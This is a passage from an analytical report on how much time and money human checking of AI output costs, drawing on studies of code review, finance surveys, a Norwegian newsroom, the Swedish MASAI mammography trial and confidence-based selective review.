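The chaining model assumed that one final check takes the same time however much AI work it covers. Meta's doubled changes and the complaints of reviewers elsewhere are reasons to doubt that for code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare, 60% said they met overly large changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% said less often. Keeping up with reviews had become harder, according to 56%, and easier, according to 22%.

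The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Houck cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on it, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week. The survey's hours are self-reported, and only 9% of those invited responded, so it may over-represent overloaded reviewers, if they were keener to answer, or under-represent them, if they were too busy. Overload probably makes some reviews less thorough. In the survey, 47% said they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said less often. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

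The interviews also explain why a change can take longer to check even when it is no bigger. Reviewers used to save time by checking code less closely if it came from a colleague whose code usually worked. That shortcut fails if the colleague hasn't read what the agent wrote, and one developer now checks every change as closely as an intern's. In addition, 49% of respondents said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, while 26% said it had become less common. In those cases, the reviewer has to work out what the change was for.

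Asked to pick the two most helpful remedies that didn't depend on AI reviewers, respondents most often chose having authors check their own changes before asking anyone else to. This moves some of the work back to the author, who knows what they asked the agent to do. It may also reduce the total work, since an author can often spot in a minute what another reviewer would need ten minutes to work out.

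### Changes that nobody reviewed

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced the review history of pull requests written by AI agents on public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the steady rate for code that people write.

That is encouraging, but much depends on how a reviewer is defined. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent for human-written changes is 21.5%. Reading your own agent's code counts as verification here, because a person has checked an AI output, but it isn't the independent second look that code review normally provides. Agarwal, Miller and their co-authors warn that the rate of independent review for agents' code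 is above or below the human rate depending on that definition. They also cite a study by Yu and others, which found that individual reviewers grew laxer over time, approving more and commenting less.

Developers also merged agents' pull requests sooner than human-written ones in every quarter of the projects' development, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). This may be partly because the agents' pull requests changed fewer lines on average. Meta's figures might lead one to expect larger changes, but they cover changes that people landed, often with AI help, whereas the open-source study covers changes that agents submitted themselves.

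Unread changes distort any average review cost that includes them. If each review costs $30 and half of all changes are merged unread, the average recorded cost is $15 a change. If the unread share falls to 14%, the average rises to $25.80. A manager would see review costs rise by 72%, although no review took longer, and might conclude that something had gone wrong when the team was only reviewing more of its changes.

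An approval doesn't prove that anyone read the change. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals had no written comment. In 509 cases, the approval came faster than a person could have read the change. One in three pull requests in team projects had no approval at all. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes people on code before they approve it, so it has an incentive to find careless reviewers, and a silent approval can follow a careful reading. The 509 fast approvals are stronger evidence of unread changes, but they are well under 1% of the sample.

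### What automated review costs and saves

AI can also do some of the reviewing cheaply. If a model reads 50,000 tokens, enough for a change and the files around it, and writes 2,000 tokens of comments, the review costs 48 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices. Five separate passes would cost $2.40. The token counts are invented, and the prices exclude the margin that a company selling automated review would add. At $90 an hour for a human reviewer, a single pass at list prices pays for itself if it saves the reviewer 20 seconds.

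Having a person decide which of the AI's comments are right costs more than generating them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of respondents who had seen AI comments on changes they were reviewing said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. If the model leaves five comments and each takes a minute to check, that adds $7.50, about 16 times the price of the tokens. A tool that finds one more real fault but leaves ten more doubtful comments may therefore not be worth using, even if it is free.

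Meta saves human time by letting the safest changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR, first excludes changes to sensitive code, such as code covered by financial-reporting law. A risk model then ranks each change by how likely it is to cause problems in production. For most code from AI agents, only the safest 20% of changes can move to the next step, or the safest 50% if the code comes from a set of instructions with a good record. For code that people write, the default is the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the change and must be at least 80% confident that everything in it is harmless. Changes that fail any step go to a human reviewer.

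Adams and colleagues give an example in which such a ranking flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so an hour of review does far more good on flagged changes.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720. The changes it landed needed undoing a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Those rates mostly show that RADAR picks safe changes, as it was built to do. To judge whether machine review is as good as human review, Meta would have to send some eligible changes to people at random. The question is partly answered in a footnote, which says that experts went through the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

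Median review time, including waiting, was 35% lower with RADAR than with human review. (The paper also reports that the time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible. It perhaps means that changes closed several times as fast.) The 35% is elapsed time, so it doesn't measure how many hours of reading Meta saved. If each of the 331,720 landed changes would otherwise have taken a person ten minutes to review, the saving would be about 55,000 hours. The true figure is lower, because some human-written changes still get a human review after they land.

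There is little evidence outside Meta that automated review saves people time. Jellyfish turned on an AI reviewer for 18 of its own engineers, and the number of pull requests they got through more than doubled, but this figure doesn't measure time spent on review. According to Woodruff's summary, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample had adopted AI review tools, but people there still did most of the reviewing, and review labour rose.

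Newman and colleagues found something similar when they asked reviewers about their own work. 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% said slower. Yet people who used AI for review had as much trouble keeping up as people who didn't, if anything slightly more, perhaps because the most overloaded reviewers are the most likely to try it. These findings can both be true because, with 35.7% more pull requests coming in, a reviewer has to spend 26% less time on each to work the same number of hours as before.

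## Office work: what workers report about time spent checking

Most office software doesn't record when somebody starts or stops checking an AI's work, so researchers usually have to ask workers how long it takes. The answers range from a few minutes per hour of AI use to more than 30 hours a week. Companies that sell to offices paid for most of the surveys that ask about checking. Central banks have run larger and more careful surveys, but these mostly ask about time saved.

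### Thirteen hours a week

In *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, published for accountants in July, Gaetano (2026) reported that checking was reducing the time AI saves. The finding comes from a survey that the accounting-software company Sage commissioned from the market-research firm IDC. In February 2026, IDC phoned 2,275 senior finance staff at companies with 20 to 1,999 employees. Nearly two-thirds were in North America and the rest in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

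*Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71% reject unexplained decisions* (Sage, 2026) reports that finance professionals spend nearly 13 hours a week "reconstructing, validating, and defending AI outputs". About 48% spend 15 hours or more, and 19% spend 30 or more. The announcement doesn't give the wording of the question. The quoted description also covers more than checking, because reconstructing a result is close to redoing the work, and defending it to a board happens after somebody has decided it is right.

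The average is also hard to reconcile with the other two figures. If the top 19% spend 35 hours a week and the next 29% spend 20, those two groups alone bring the average to about 12.5 hours, leaving only about an hour a week for each of the remaining 52%. A 13-hour average is also odd because 62% of respondents in the same survey said their finance operations were still mainly manual or rules-based, which should leave them less AI output to check. Some respondents may have reported their whole team's hours.

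IDC's white paper also reports that respondents expected to lose about 26% of their projected productivity gains to working out how the AI had reached its results. If the 13 hours were that 26%, the full projected gain would be 50 hours a week. That is more than most people work, so either the two figures must measure different things or one of them is wrong.

Sage sells accounting AI that it promotes as explainable. According to Insightful Accountant's summary, *Sage releases IDC whitepaper*, the white paper concludes that the main obstacle to using AI in finance is trust rather than what the models can do. That doesn't make the 13-hour figure wrong, but a larger number helps Sage market its product. Datarails, another finance-software company, published a similar finding three months later. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that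 the vast majority of chief financial officers in the Datarails report don't trust AI to produce board-ready material.

### Workslop and other rework

In 2025, researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, surveyed 1,150 US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. This figure covers only workslop, so it shouldn't be applied to all AI-generated work. If one AI document in ten were workslop, two hours for each would average 12 minutes per document, not counting the time spent checking the other nine. Much of the two hours is probably spent on repair rather than checking.

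Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed about 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, half of them in leadership roles. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*, 85% said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Nearly 40% of the time saved went to rework, so someone who saved five hours would keep about three.

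Foxit, which sells document software, reports almost no gain. In TechRadar's *The verification economy is redefining productivity*, Foxit's head of marketing writes that executives save 4.6 hours a week with AI but gain only 16 minutes after verifying and correcting its output. Ordinary users lose 14 minutes. But the 16 minutes is a small difference between two large guesses. If the executives' true saving were 10% smaller than they thought, they would lose about 12 minutes.

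*What Is the AI Rework Tax?* (Tech.co, 2026) gives the clearest account of how a survey calculated its figure. Tech.co, a business-software site that earns commission on some of the products it links to, asked 300 owners and chief executives of small and medium-sized businesses how much time they spend "reviewing, editing, or fact-checking AI work" for every hour of AI use. Respondents chose a range, such as 5–15 minutes. Tech.co replaced each range with its midpoint and averaged the results, which gave 16 minutes, or 26% of an hour.

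Tech.co then presents this as 26% of the time AI saves, which isn't what it asked. Sixteen minutes is about 9% of the saving if an hour of using AI saves three hours of work, but 80% if it saves 20 minutes. The match with the 26% in IDC's white paper is a coincidence, though readers who see both figures in the press could easily take one as confirming the other.

Tech.co also found that businesses that spent under five minutes per hour on review reported saving the least time. Careful checking may make AI more useful, or people who use AI only for small jobs may have little output to check and not much time to save.

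### What central banks ask

Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) uses an online survey of 5,512 Korean workers, funded by the Bank of Korea, run in May and June 2025 and weighted to match the country's workforce. Respondents picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and said how AI had changed the weekly hours each task took. Among those who had used AI for work in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%, though about half reported almost no change. A follow-up in June 2026 put the reduction at 3.9%, or 1.5 hours a week, according to Central Banking's *Time saved by AI does not increase output*.

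Suh and Oh don't describe a separate question about checking, but their question about time saved partly accounts for it. Someone who saves an hour on drafting and spends 20 minutes checking the draft should report a saving of 40 minutes, if they remember the time spent checking. In the paper's economic model, verification is one of several frictions that reduce the benefit of AI, along with writing prompts and coordinating with colleagues. The survey can't show how much each friction reduces the benefit.

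The European Central Bank surveys about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro-area countries. In 2026, 52% of workers used AI on the job, and users reported saving a median of three hours a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The bank equates this to 7.7% of working time for those who save any, or about 3.8% across all workers, in a passage quoted in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*. In the United States, the share of working hours saved has risen steadily in a quarterly survey charted by the FRED Blog.

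These results make 13 hours of checking look like an exception. To come out three hours ahead, a finance manager who spent 13 hours a week checking would need AI to save 16 hours elsewhere. Some heavy users may manage that, but it can't be typical. The central banks' surveys are better evidence on whether AI saves time overall, because their samples represent the whole workforce and neither bank sells a product to reduce checking. However, the surveys can't show how much more time people would save if checking were easier.

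Employers may also not benefit from the time workers save. Suh and Oh asked respondents to rate their current output on a scale where their output before AI was 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). They conclude that many workers use the time saved to make their working day less intense. Alexander Bick, one of the economists behind the US survey, expects firms to notice eventually and ask for more output, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*.

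### From reported hours to a cost

A firm that trusted one of these numbers and wanted to enter it in the cost identity would first have to separate time spent checking from time spent on repairs. This may be difficult, because a tax adviser reading an AI memo may fix a sentence, recalculate a deduction and rewrite a paragraph without noting which work is review and which is repair. The split affects what a better model is worth. Halving the error rate would save about six minutes per hour of AI use if 12 of Tech.co's 16 minutes are repair, but only about two if four are.

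Workers also estimate these minutes from memory, which can be quite inaccurate, as it was for METR's developers. Asking about a typical week probably makes the estimates worse, because an afternoon lost to an invented citation is easier to remember than fifty uneventful checks.

Checking has no natural end. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are writing is done. A checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Finding one starts another round of correcting and rechecking. One adviser could therefore spend ten minutes on a memo and an equally competent adviser could spend an hour on it, and a survey would record both figures as the time checking takes.

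None of the surveys that ask about checking appears to subtract the time people already spent checking human work. IDC's white paper puts the cost of 13 hours of checking a week at about $78,000 a year for a senior employee who costs the company $250,000. If that employee used to spend ten hours a week checking spreadsheets from junior staff, AI has added three hours, which cost about $18,000 a year. The junior staff may also have saved time.

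Studies differ on whether they count checking time as a cost. Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs* describes a study that combined 277 accountants' reports on three consecutive workweeks with software records from 79 small and midsize firms. With AI, about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week moved from routine data entry to work such as client communication and quality assurance. The study counts this shift as a benefit, whereas Sage's survey would have counted some of the same hours as part of the "verification tax".

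Some of the extra work falls on people the survey didn't ask. An employee who sends a colleague an unchecked report can truthfully say that AI saved them two hours, while the colleague spends the afternoon fixing it. TechRound reports a survey by the bookkeeping-software company Dext in which 44% of accountants said they spent up to three hours a month correcting AI-driven mistakes, and 39% said between four and ten. This work usually falls outside the planned schedule, and client businesses get extra bills for it. Those bills are among the few places where the cost is priced separately, but they cover repairing errors that weren't caught rather than checking for them.

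A company's accounts record an adviser's salary but not how much time the adviser spends checking AI output. A firm that bills by the hour already keeps timesheets and could add a code for this checking, but its reason for doing so may be disappearing. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing* that the number of tax practitioners who use AI for research has nearly doubled in a year, and that this has led them to explore other ways of charging. A client who pays a fixed fee per memo has no interest in how the hours were spent, although the firm still needs to know whether the memo is profitable.

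### The break-even price of an error

Lijo's proposed measure avoids most of these problems by not trying to isolate checking. A firm assigns similar tasks at random, some to be done with AI and some without, and records the total time from receiving each task to handing over the finished work. Afterwards, an auditor who doesn't know which is which examines the finished work from both groups for errors. Lijo then divides one difference by the other:

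λ = (minutes saved per task) / (extra errors per task)

The result, λ (lambda), is how long an escaped error can take to fix before AI stops saving the firm time. If AI saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, λ is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes (ten hours). If each error takes two hours to fix, the extra errors add an average of 3.6 minutes per task, and the firm still saves 14.4 minutes. If each takes 20 hours, they add 36 minutes per task, and the firm loses 18.

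| Minutes saved per task | Extra errors per 100 tasks | When AI is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | If an error costs less than 600 minutes |
| 18 | 1 | If an error costs less than 1,800 minutes |
| 18 | −1 (one fewer) | Always |
| −10 (slower) | −2 (two fewer) | If an error costs more than 500 minutes |

Health economists use the same kind of ratio to compare the extra cost of a treatment with the extra health it produces. The ratio is useful here because measuring it doesn't require guessing what an error costs. A firm that prepares board papers and one that makes internal slides can therefore reach opposite decisions from the same result.

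The method also handles the accounting difficulties fairly well. Nobody has to identify which minutes were spent checking. The comparison group already includes any review that people would have given to human work, and an employee who saves time by not checking will have more errors in the audit. GDPval's formula can't show this effect because it assumes that every review is correct. The firm does have to add up the time of everyone who works on the task before delivery, including colleagues who spend time on someone else's draft.

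An audit that misses errors makes AI look better than it is. If the auditor finds only 80% of the errors in both groups, they count 2.4 extra errors per 100 tasks instead of three, and λ rises from 600 minutes to 750. Errors differ in seriousness, so a firm may need to count wrong figures and clumsy sentences separately.

The bigger problem is the number of audits needed. Suppose 5% of finished tasks contain an error without AI and 8% with it. If the firm audited 100 tasks of each kind, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points either way, too wide to tell whether AI makes the work worse. Auditing 1,000 of each would cut the margin to about two points, but λ could still be anything from about 350 to 2,100 minutes. At half an hour each, those 2,000 audits would take 1,000 hours. A large accounting firm could do that once for a common type of memo, but hardly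 for every kind of work and every new model.

### A newsroom that checks everything

VG, the biggest newspaper in Norway, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model proposes a headline and details such as search terms. A second model checks these suggestions. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks what is left, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen, asked three Norwegian news organisations what this human checking costs and found that "nobody had a measured figure". Two of the three organisations help fund the research centre Trattner directs.

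The best estimates came from *Bergens Tidende*, a regional daily whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. AI writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that a reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check it, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

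Counting only the reporter's time, checking is faster than writing throughout Vold's range. If editors would have read a version the reporter wrote anyway, their time cancels out and AI saves the newspaper between one minute and nearly five per story. If they read the AI version only as an extra precaution, the result ranges from saving nearly four minutes to losing one. Neither range includes time spent on fixes, which Vold guesses one short version in ten needs.

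Trattner attributes the short checking time to the reporter's knowledge of the story. The reporter has just written it and knows what a correct summary would contain, whereas an office worker who receives a colleague's AI report may have to find out the right answer before judging it. This is plausible and fits the pattern in code review, where people who already knew the code did most of the reviewing. But the task is also unusually easy. Vold says there are "almost never hallucinations" in the summaries, while Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at VG's parent company, calls hallucinations "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner can't separate the effect of an easy task from that of a knowledgeable checker.

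A newsroom like this can use its software, rather than timesheets, to count the suggestions and the second model's rejections. The software could also compare each suggestion with the published version to see how often journalists change something. These records wouldn't show whether a journalist who left a headline unchanged had read it carefully, or at all. The software could log how long the suggestion stayed on the screen, but the journalist might have spent that time on something else, such as a phone call.

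Escaped errors are even harder to measure. As far as *Bergens Tidende* knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one of these summaries. That is reassuring, because readers would probably complain about a disastrous error, but they may never complain about a summary that leaves out the main point. To calculate λ, the newspaper would have to write some of the summaries by hand again and have someone audit both kinds without knowing which were which. At 15 to 20 stories a day, collecting 1,000 of each would take about four months.

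## Breast-cancer screening and the choice of which outputs a person checks

Breast-cancer screening is a good place to test selective review, in which people check some cases more thoroughly than others or leave some unchecked. A cancer that radiologists miss often turns up later in a cancer register, so a screening programme can find out about many of its mistakes, whereas a newspaper may never find out which of its AI summaries left out the main point.

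European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The radiologists can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,270 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

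### Sweden's MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, which ran at four Swedish screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022, tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need a second reading. Hospital software randomly assigned 105,934 women, after their scans, to standard double reading or to reading with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

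In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The vendor had set the scale so that about a tenth of scans would get each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scans scoring 8 or more they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

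| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among the recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial can't show how much of the increase in detection came from sorting the scans and how much from the marks, because the AI group had both. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers.

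The last row of the table is screening's closest equivalent to a count of escaped errors, although some of these cancers will have grown after the scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that the interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). They had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result did rule that out. The data are still compatible with an 18% increase, so they don't show that AI reduced these cancers.

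An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why the sorting worked. The last column below roughly estimates the cost of second readings per extra cancer found. It uses a Swedish hospital's cost of €2.70 a reading and assumes that a second reader finds one more cancer for every ten the first finds, roughly in line with the meta-analysis.

| AI risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer | Cost of second readings per extra cancer |
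|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | €137,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | €5,700 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | €410 |

Reading every scan twice costs about €6,100 per extra cancer found, based on the meta-analysis's figure. A programme willing to pay that should arguably also give a second reading to scans that score 8 or 9, unless the AI's marks have already helped the first reader find most of the cancers a second reader would find. Linköping University Hospital, which has used Transpara since 2021, reads those scans twice.

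### What the saved readings are worth

The trial counted readings but didn't time them. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) used software records of 438,484 readings in Norway, with a mean of 41 seconds and a median of 25. It excluded readings of more than ten minutes, assuming the radiologist had been interrupted, and allowed one minute per reading in its estimates.

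Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, put the reading rate at 29 women an hour and the cost of a radiologist at €79 an hour. Their rate may be lower because it includes pauses between scans, which a timer on each scan leaves out. The table applies these reading times and the €79 hourly cost to the 48,444 readings that MASAI avoided.

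| Reading time | Source | Hours saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 seconds | Measured in Norway | 552 | €43,600 |
| 60 seconds | Norwegian allowance | 807 | €63,800 |
| 72 seconds | Lång and colleagues' assumption | 969 | €76,500 |
| 124 seconds | Lyth and colleagues' estimate | 1,670 | €132,000 |

Lyth and colleagues give a licence fee of €1.90 per examination, which would total about €100,800 for the women in MASAI's AI group. At these prices, the saved readings cover the licence fee only if each reading takes longer than about 95 seconds, which is more than twice the time measured in Norway.

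The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change how long each reading takes, which is uncertain. Radiologists need time to look at the AI's marks, but they may read low-scoring scans faster. Extra recalls can also cancel out the saving. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, and estimate that replacing one of the two readers of each scan in Norway with AI would save 3.3 person-years of work. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add more than four person-years. MASAI had 83 extra recalls, or about 83 hours of work at the same rate, but 76 of them were women with cancer, so few people would consider that time wasted.

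Even a large cut in the time spent reading screening mammograms may do little to ease the shortage of radiologists. Radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend only 9% of their working time on this task, so halving it would free 4.5% of their time.

#### Counting the cost of treatment too

Lyth and colleagues also modelled the costs of screening 1,000 women every two years from age 40 to 74. They used Linköping's rule, under which scans that score 8 to 10 get two readings. Fewer readings saved €20,703, but the AI licence cost €20,840, so AI saved nothing on reading. With MASAI's rule, screening as a whole cost €5,394 less than it did with standard double reading.

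The model still favours AI under Linköping's rule, because it predicts that treating cancer would cost €59,872 less. That prediction looks too optimistic. Lyth and colleagues assumed that each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer between screenings, which roughly halves the number of cancers between screenings. In MASAI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the rest might otherwise have been found at a later screening. Finding those earlier could still save money, but probably less than the model predicts.

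How much AI saves depends heavily on the cost of a reading. In a British evaluation, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) use data from a different Swedish trial and a different AI system. They put staff costs at £25.11 per reading, roughly ten times the Swedish figure. The AI costs £5.91 per scan, of which £2.02 is for the licence and £3.89 is for computing, governance, and staff time to introduce and oversee it. If a British programme avoided as many readings per woman as MASAI did, it would save about £23 per scan on readings and spend about £6 on the AI.

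Hill and Roadevin estimate that replacing one of the two readers with AI saves £31 per woman invited over a lifetime, while keeping both readers and adding AI costs £73 more. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), which uses an American model, estimates that adding AI to standard 3D mammography also raises costs, by $303,279 for each extra year of life in good health. That is about three times the study's limit for cost-effectiveness. AI therefore seems to save money mainly where it replaces a human reading.

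### A general rule for dividing the cases

MASAI tested a single cut-off, and testing each alternative the same way would require another 100,000 women. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, whose fact-checking experiment was described earlier, offer a way to compare many rules using data from one. They show that, under one main assumption, a designer needs to know only how often the AI gives each level of confidence and how accurate people are when they see that level.

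Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the statements the AI rates at 70% are true. V(x) is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see the estimate x. Without a person, the AI would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If that probability is greater than V(x), the designer lets the AI decide. Otherwise, the designer sends the case to a person.

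Here is an example with invented numbers, which groups cases by how sure the AI is of its answer.

| AI's confidence | Share of cases | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right | More accurate choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 98% | 93% | AI |
| 85% | 20% | 85% | 86% | Person |
| 60% | 30% | 60% | 75% | Person |

The AI gets 84% of the answers right when it decides every case alone, and people get 86.2% right when they decide every case with its help. Dividing the cases as in the last column gives 88.7%, with people looking at only half of them.

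The basic rule maximises accuracy and treats review as free, but a cost is easy to add. In the middle group, people get one more case in 100 right than the AI does. At $30 a review, preventing one error therefore costs $3,000 in that group, compared with $200 in the last group. If an error does $500 of damage, only the last group is worth reviewing. Leaving the middle group to the AI reduces accuracy from 88.7% to 88.5% and cuts the number of reviews by two-fifths.

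To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues recruited people online and gave each 30 statements from a database that records which are true. For each one, participants saw the AI's estimate and a link to a Google search, and moved a slider to show how likely they thought the statement was to be true. The researchers then calculated how often people were right at each level of x. A firm that already shows its staff an AI's estimates, and later learns the right answers, could make the same calculation from its own records.

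The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone told "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI rated that statement at 70% or 70% is the average for a batch in which half the statements were rated 50% and half 90%. If this holds, V also predicts accuracy under untested rules, such as telling people only the AI's average estimate for the cases they receive.

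Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a second stage, in which each participant judged eight statements under each of five rules:

- The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest with its estimate.
- The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest without its estimate.
- People decide everything with the AI's estimate.
- People decide everything without it.
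- People decide everything and see only one of three signals, like a traffic light.

The predicted accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy for every rule. The first rule did best, but its lead over the second was not statistically significant. When people made every decision, the traffic light did about as well as the full estimate.

This strongly supports the method, at least for fact-checking by the public. It may work less well in radiology. The assumption tends to fail when people and the AI rely on the same evidence, because people then have least to add in the cases where the AI is uncertain. In the experiment, people's own judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20). A radiologist looks at the same image as the AI, so the correlation could well be higher. V could also change if reviewers become less vigilant as errors become rare.

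Agarwal and colleagues also used the method to calculate what would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model used in the experiment. The best rule would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. Their checks would add almost nothing to accuracy compared with letting the AI decide everything, so review would probably no longer be worth its cost on this task.

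### When the AI has to state its own confidence

Transpara produces a risk score for every scan, but many office tools produce only an answer. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of a tool's output a regulated financial firm would have to review with and without a stated confidence. Ahuja tested four language models on six kinds of document work, including extracting the terms of a fund, comparing names with a watch list and reconciling account balances. Each model was run in three setups. In the plain setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each item, state its confidence and give no answer if the document didn't support one. In the third, it did all of this and then checked its own work.

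The review burden is the share of items a person must read to leave no more than 1% of all items wrong. The reviewer starts with the items that have the lowest stated confidence and works up to a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half, as a firm would set it in a pilot and then apply it to new work. For comparison, the hindsight estimate uses the cut-off that works best once the errors are known.

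| Setup | Share to review | Share with hindsight | First figure ÷ second | Runs that stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 37.5% | 2.7 | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 48.8% | 40.0% | 1.2 | 17 of 20 |
| Also checks its own work | 43.5% | 47.0% | 0.9 | 16 of 20 |

Ahuja's conclusion that hindsight understates the burden by about 2.7 times holds only for the plain setup. For the second setup, the factor is about 1.2. For the third, the hindsight figure is higher than the one from cut-offs set in advance, presumably because those cut-offs let reviewers skip too much, and the error limit failed in four of 20 runs.

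The 100% for the plain setup is also partly a result of the method, because Ahuja counts every item as needing review when there is no stated confidence to sort by. But plain tools got only 3.8% of items wrong on average, so a firm could leave a random quarter of the items unread and still expect no more than 1% of the total to be wrong. For extracting fund terms, where every setup got every item right, the firm might not need to read any once it had tested enough of them to be sure.

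The 49% figure is more useful, though it has limits. It is a share of items, not of time, and the items a model is least sure about may take longest to check. Citations might make each check quicker, but Ahuja didn't time any reviews. The calculation also seems to assume that reviewers catch every error they read. If 52 items in 1,000 are wrong and reviewers read 42 of those, ten errors remain. A reviewer who catches only 90% of the 42 misses about four more, which puts the total above the 1% limit.

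The confidence signal was weak. Ahuja measured the chance that a right item has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. In the second setup the average was 63%, and for summaries of long documents it was only 52%. A firm that applied the 49% to its summaries could leave many errors unread. The study is also small, and four of its six tasks used artificial documents that are tidier than real ones.

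### What selective review depends on

Confidence scores have to be accurate as well as informative. A tool that states 95% for every item and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give a reviewer no way to choose what to read. A tool can also rank items well but give scores that are too high. Suppose a firm leaves 500 memos unread because the AI is 98% sure of each. If only 90% are right, 50 faulty memos reach clients instead of the expected ten. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can correct inflated scores by comparing past scores with the right answers, so this is mostly a problem for firms that don't have those answers.

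Sweden learns of missed cancers from pathology reports and its cancer registry, although the MASAI trial did not publish its count of cancers diagnosed between screenings until 2026. An accounting firm has no register of faulty memos. If its advisers read only the memos that the AI flags, they never see the errors in the others, and the firm's records will make the AI's sorting look better than it is. The firm therefore has to audit a random sample of the unread memos. Auditing about 350, as in the earlier calculation for a firm that wants to stop checking, would be a small expense for a firm that skips 50,000 memos a year but would cancel most of the saving for one that skips 500.

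The auditor's answers can be wrong too. Ahuja found an error in the study's own answer key. The key had marked two models wrong when they were right, and it made a third model appear perfect because that model had made the same mistake.

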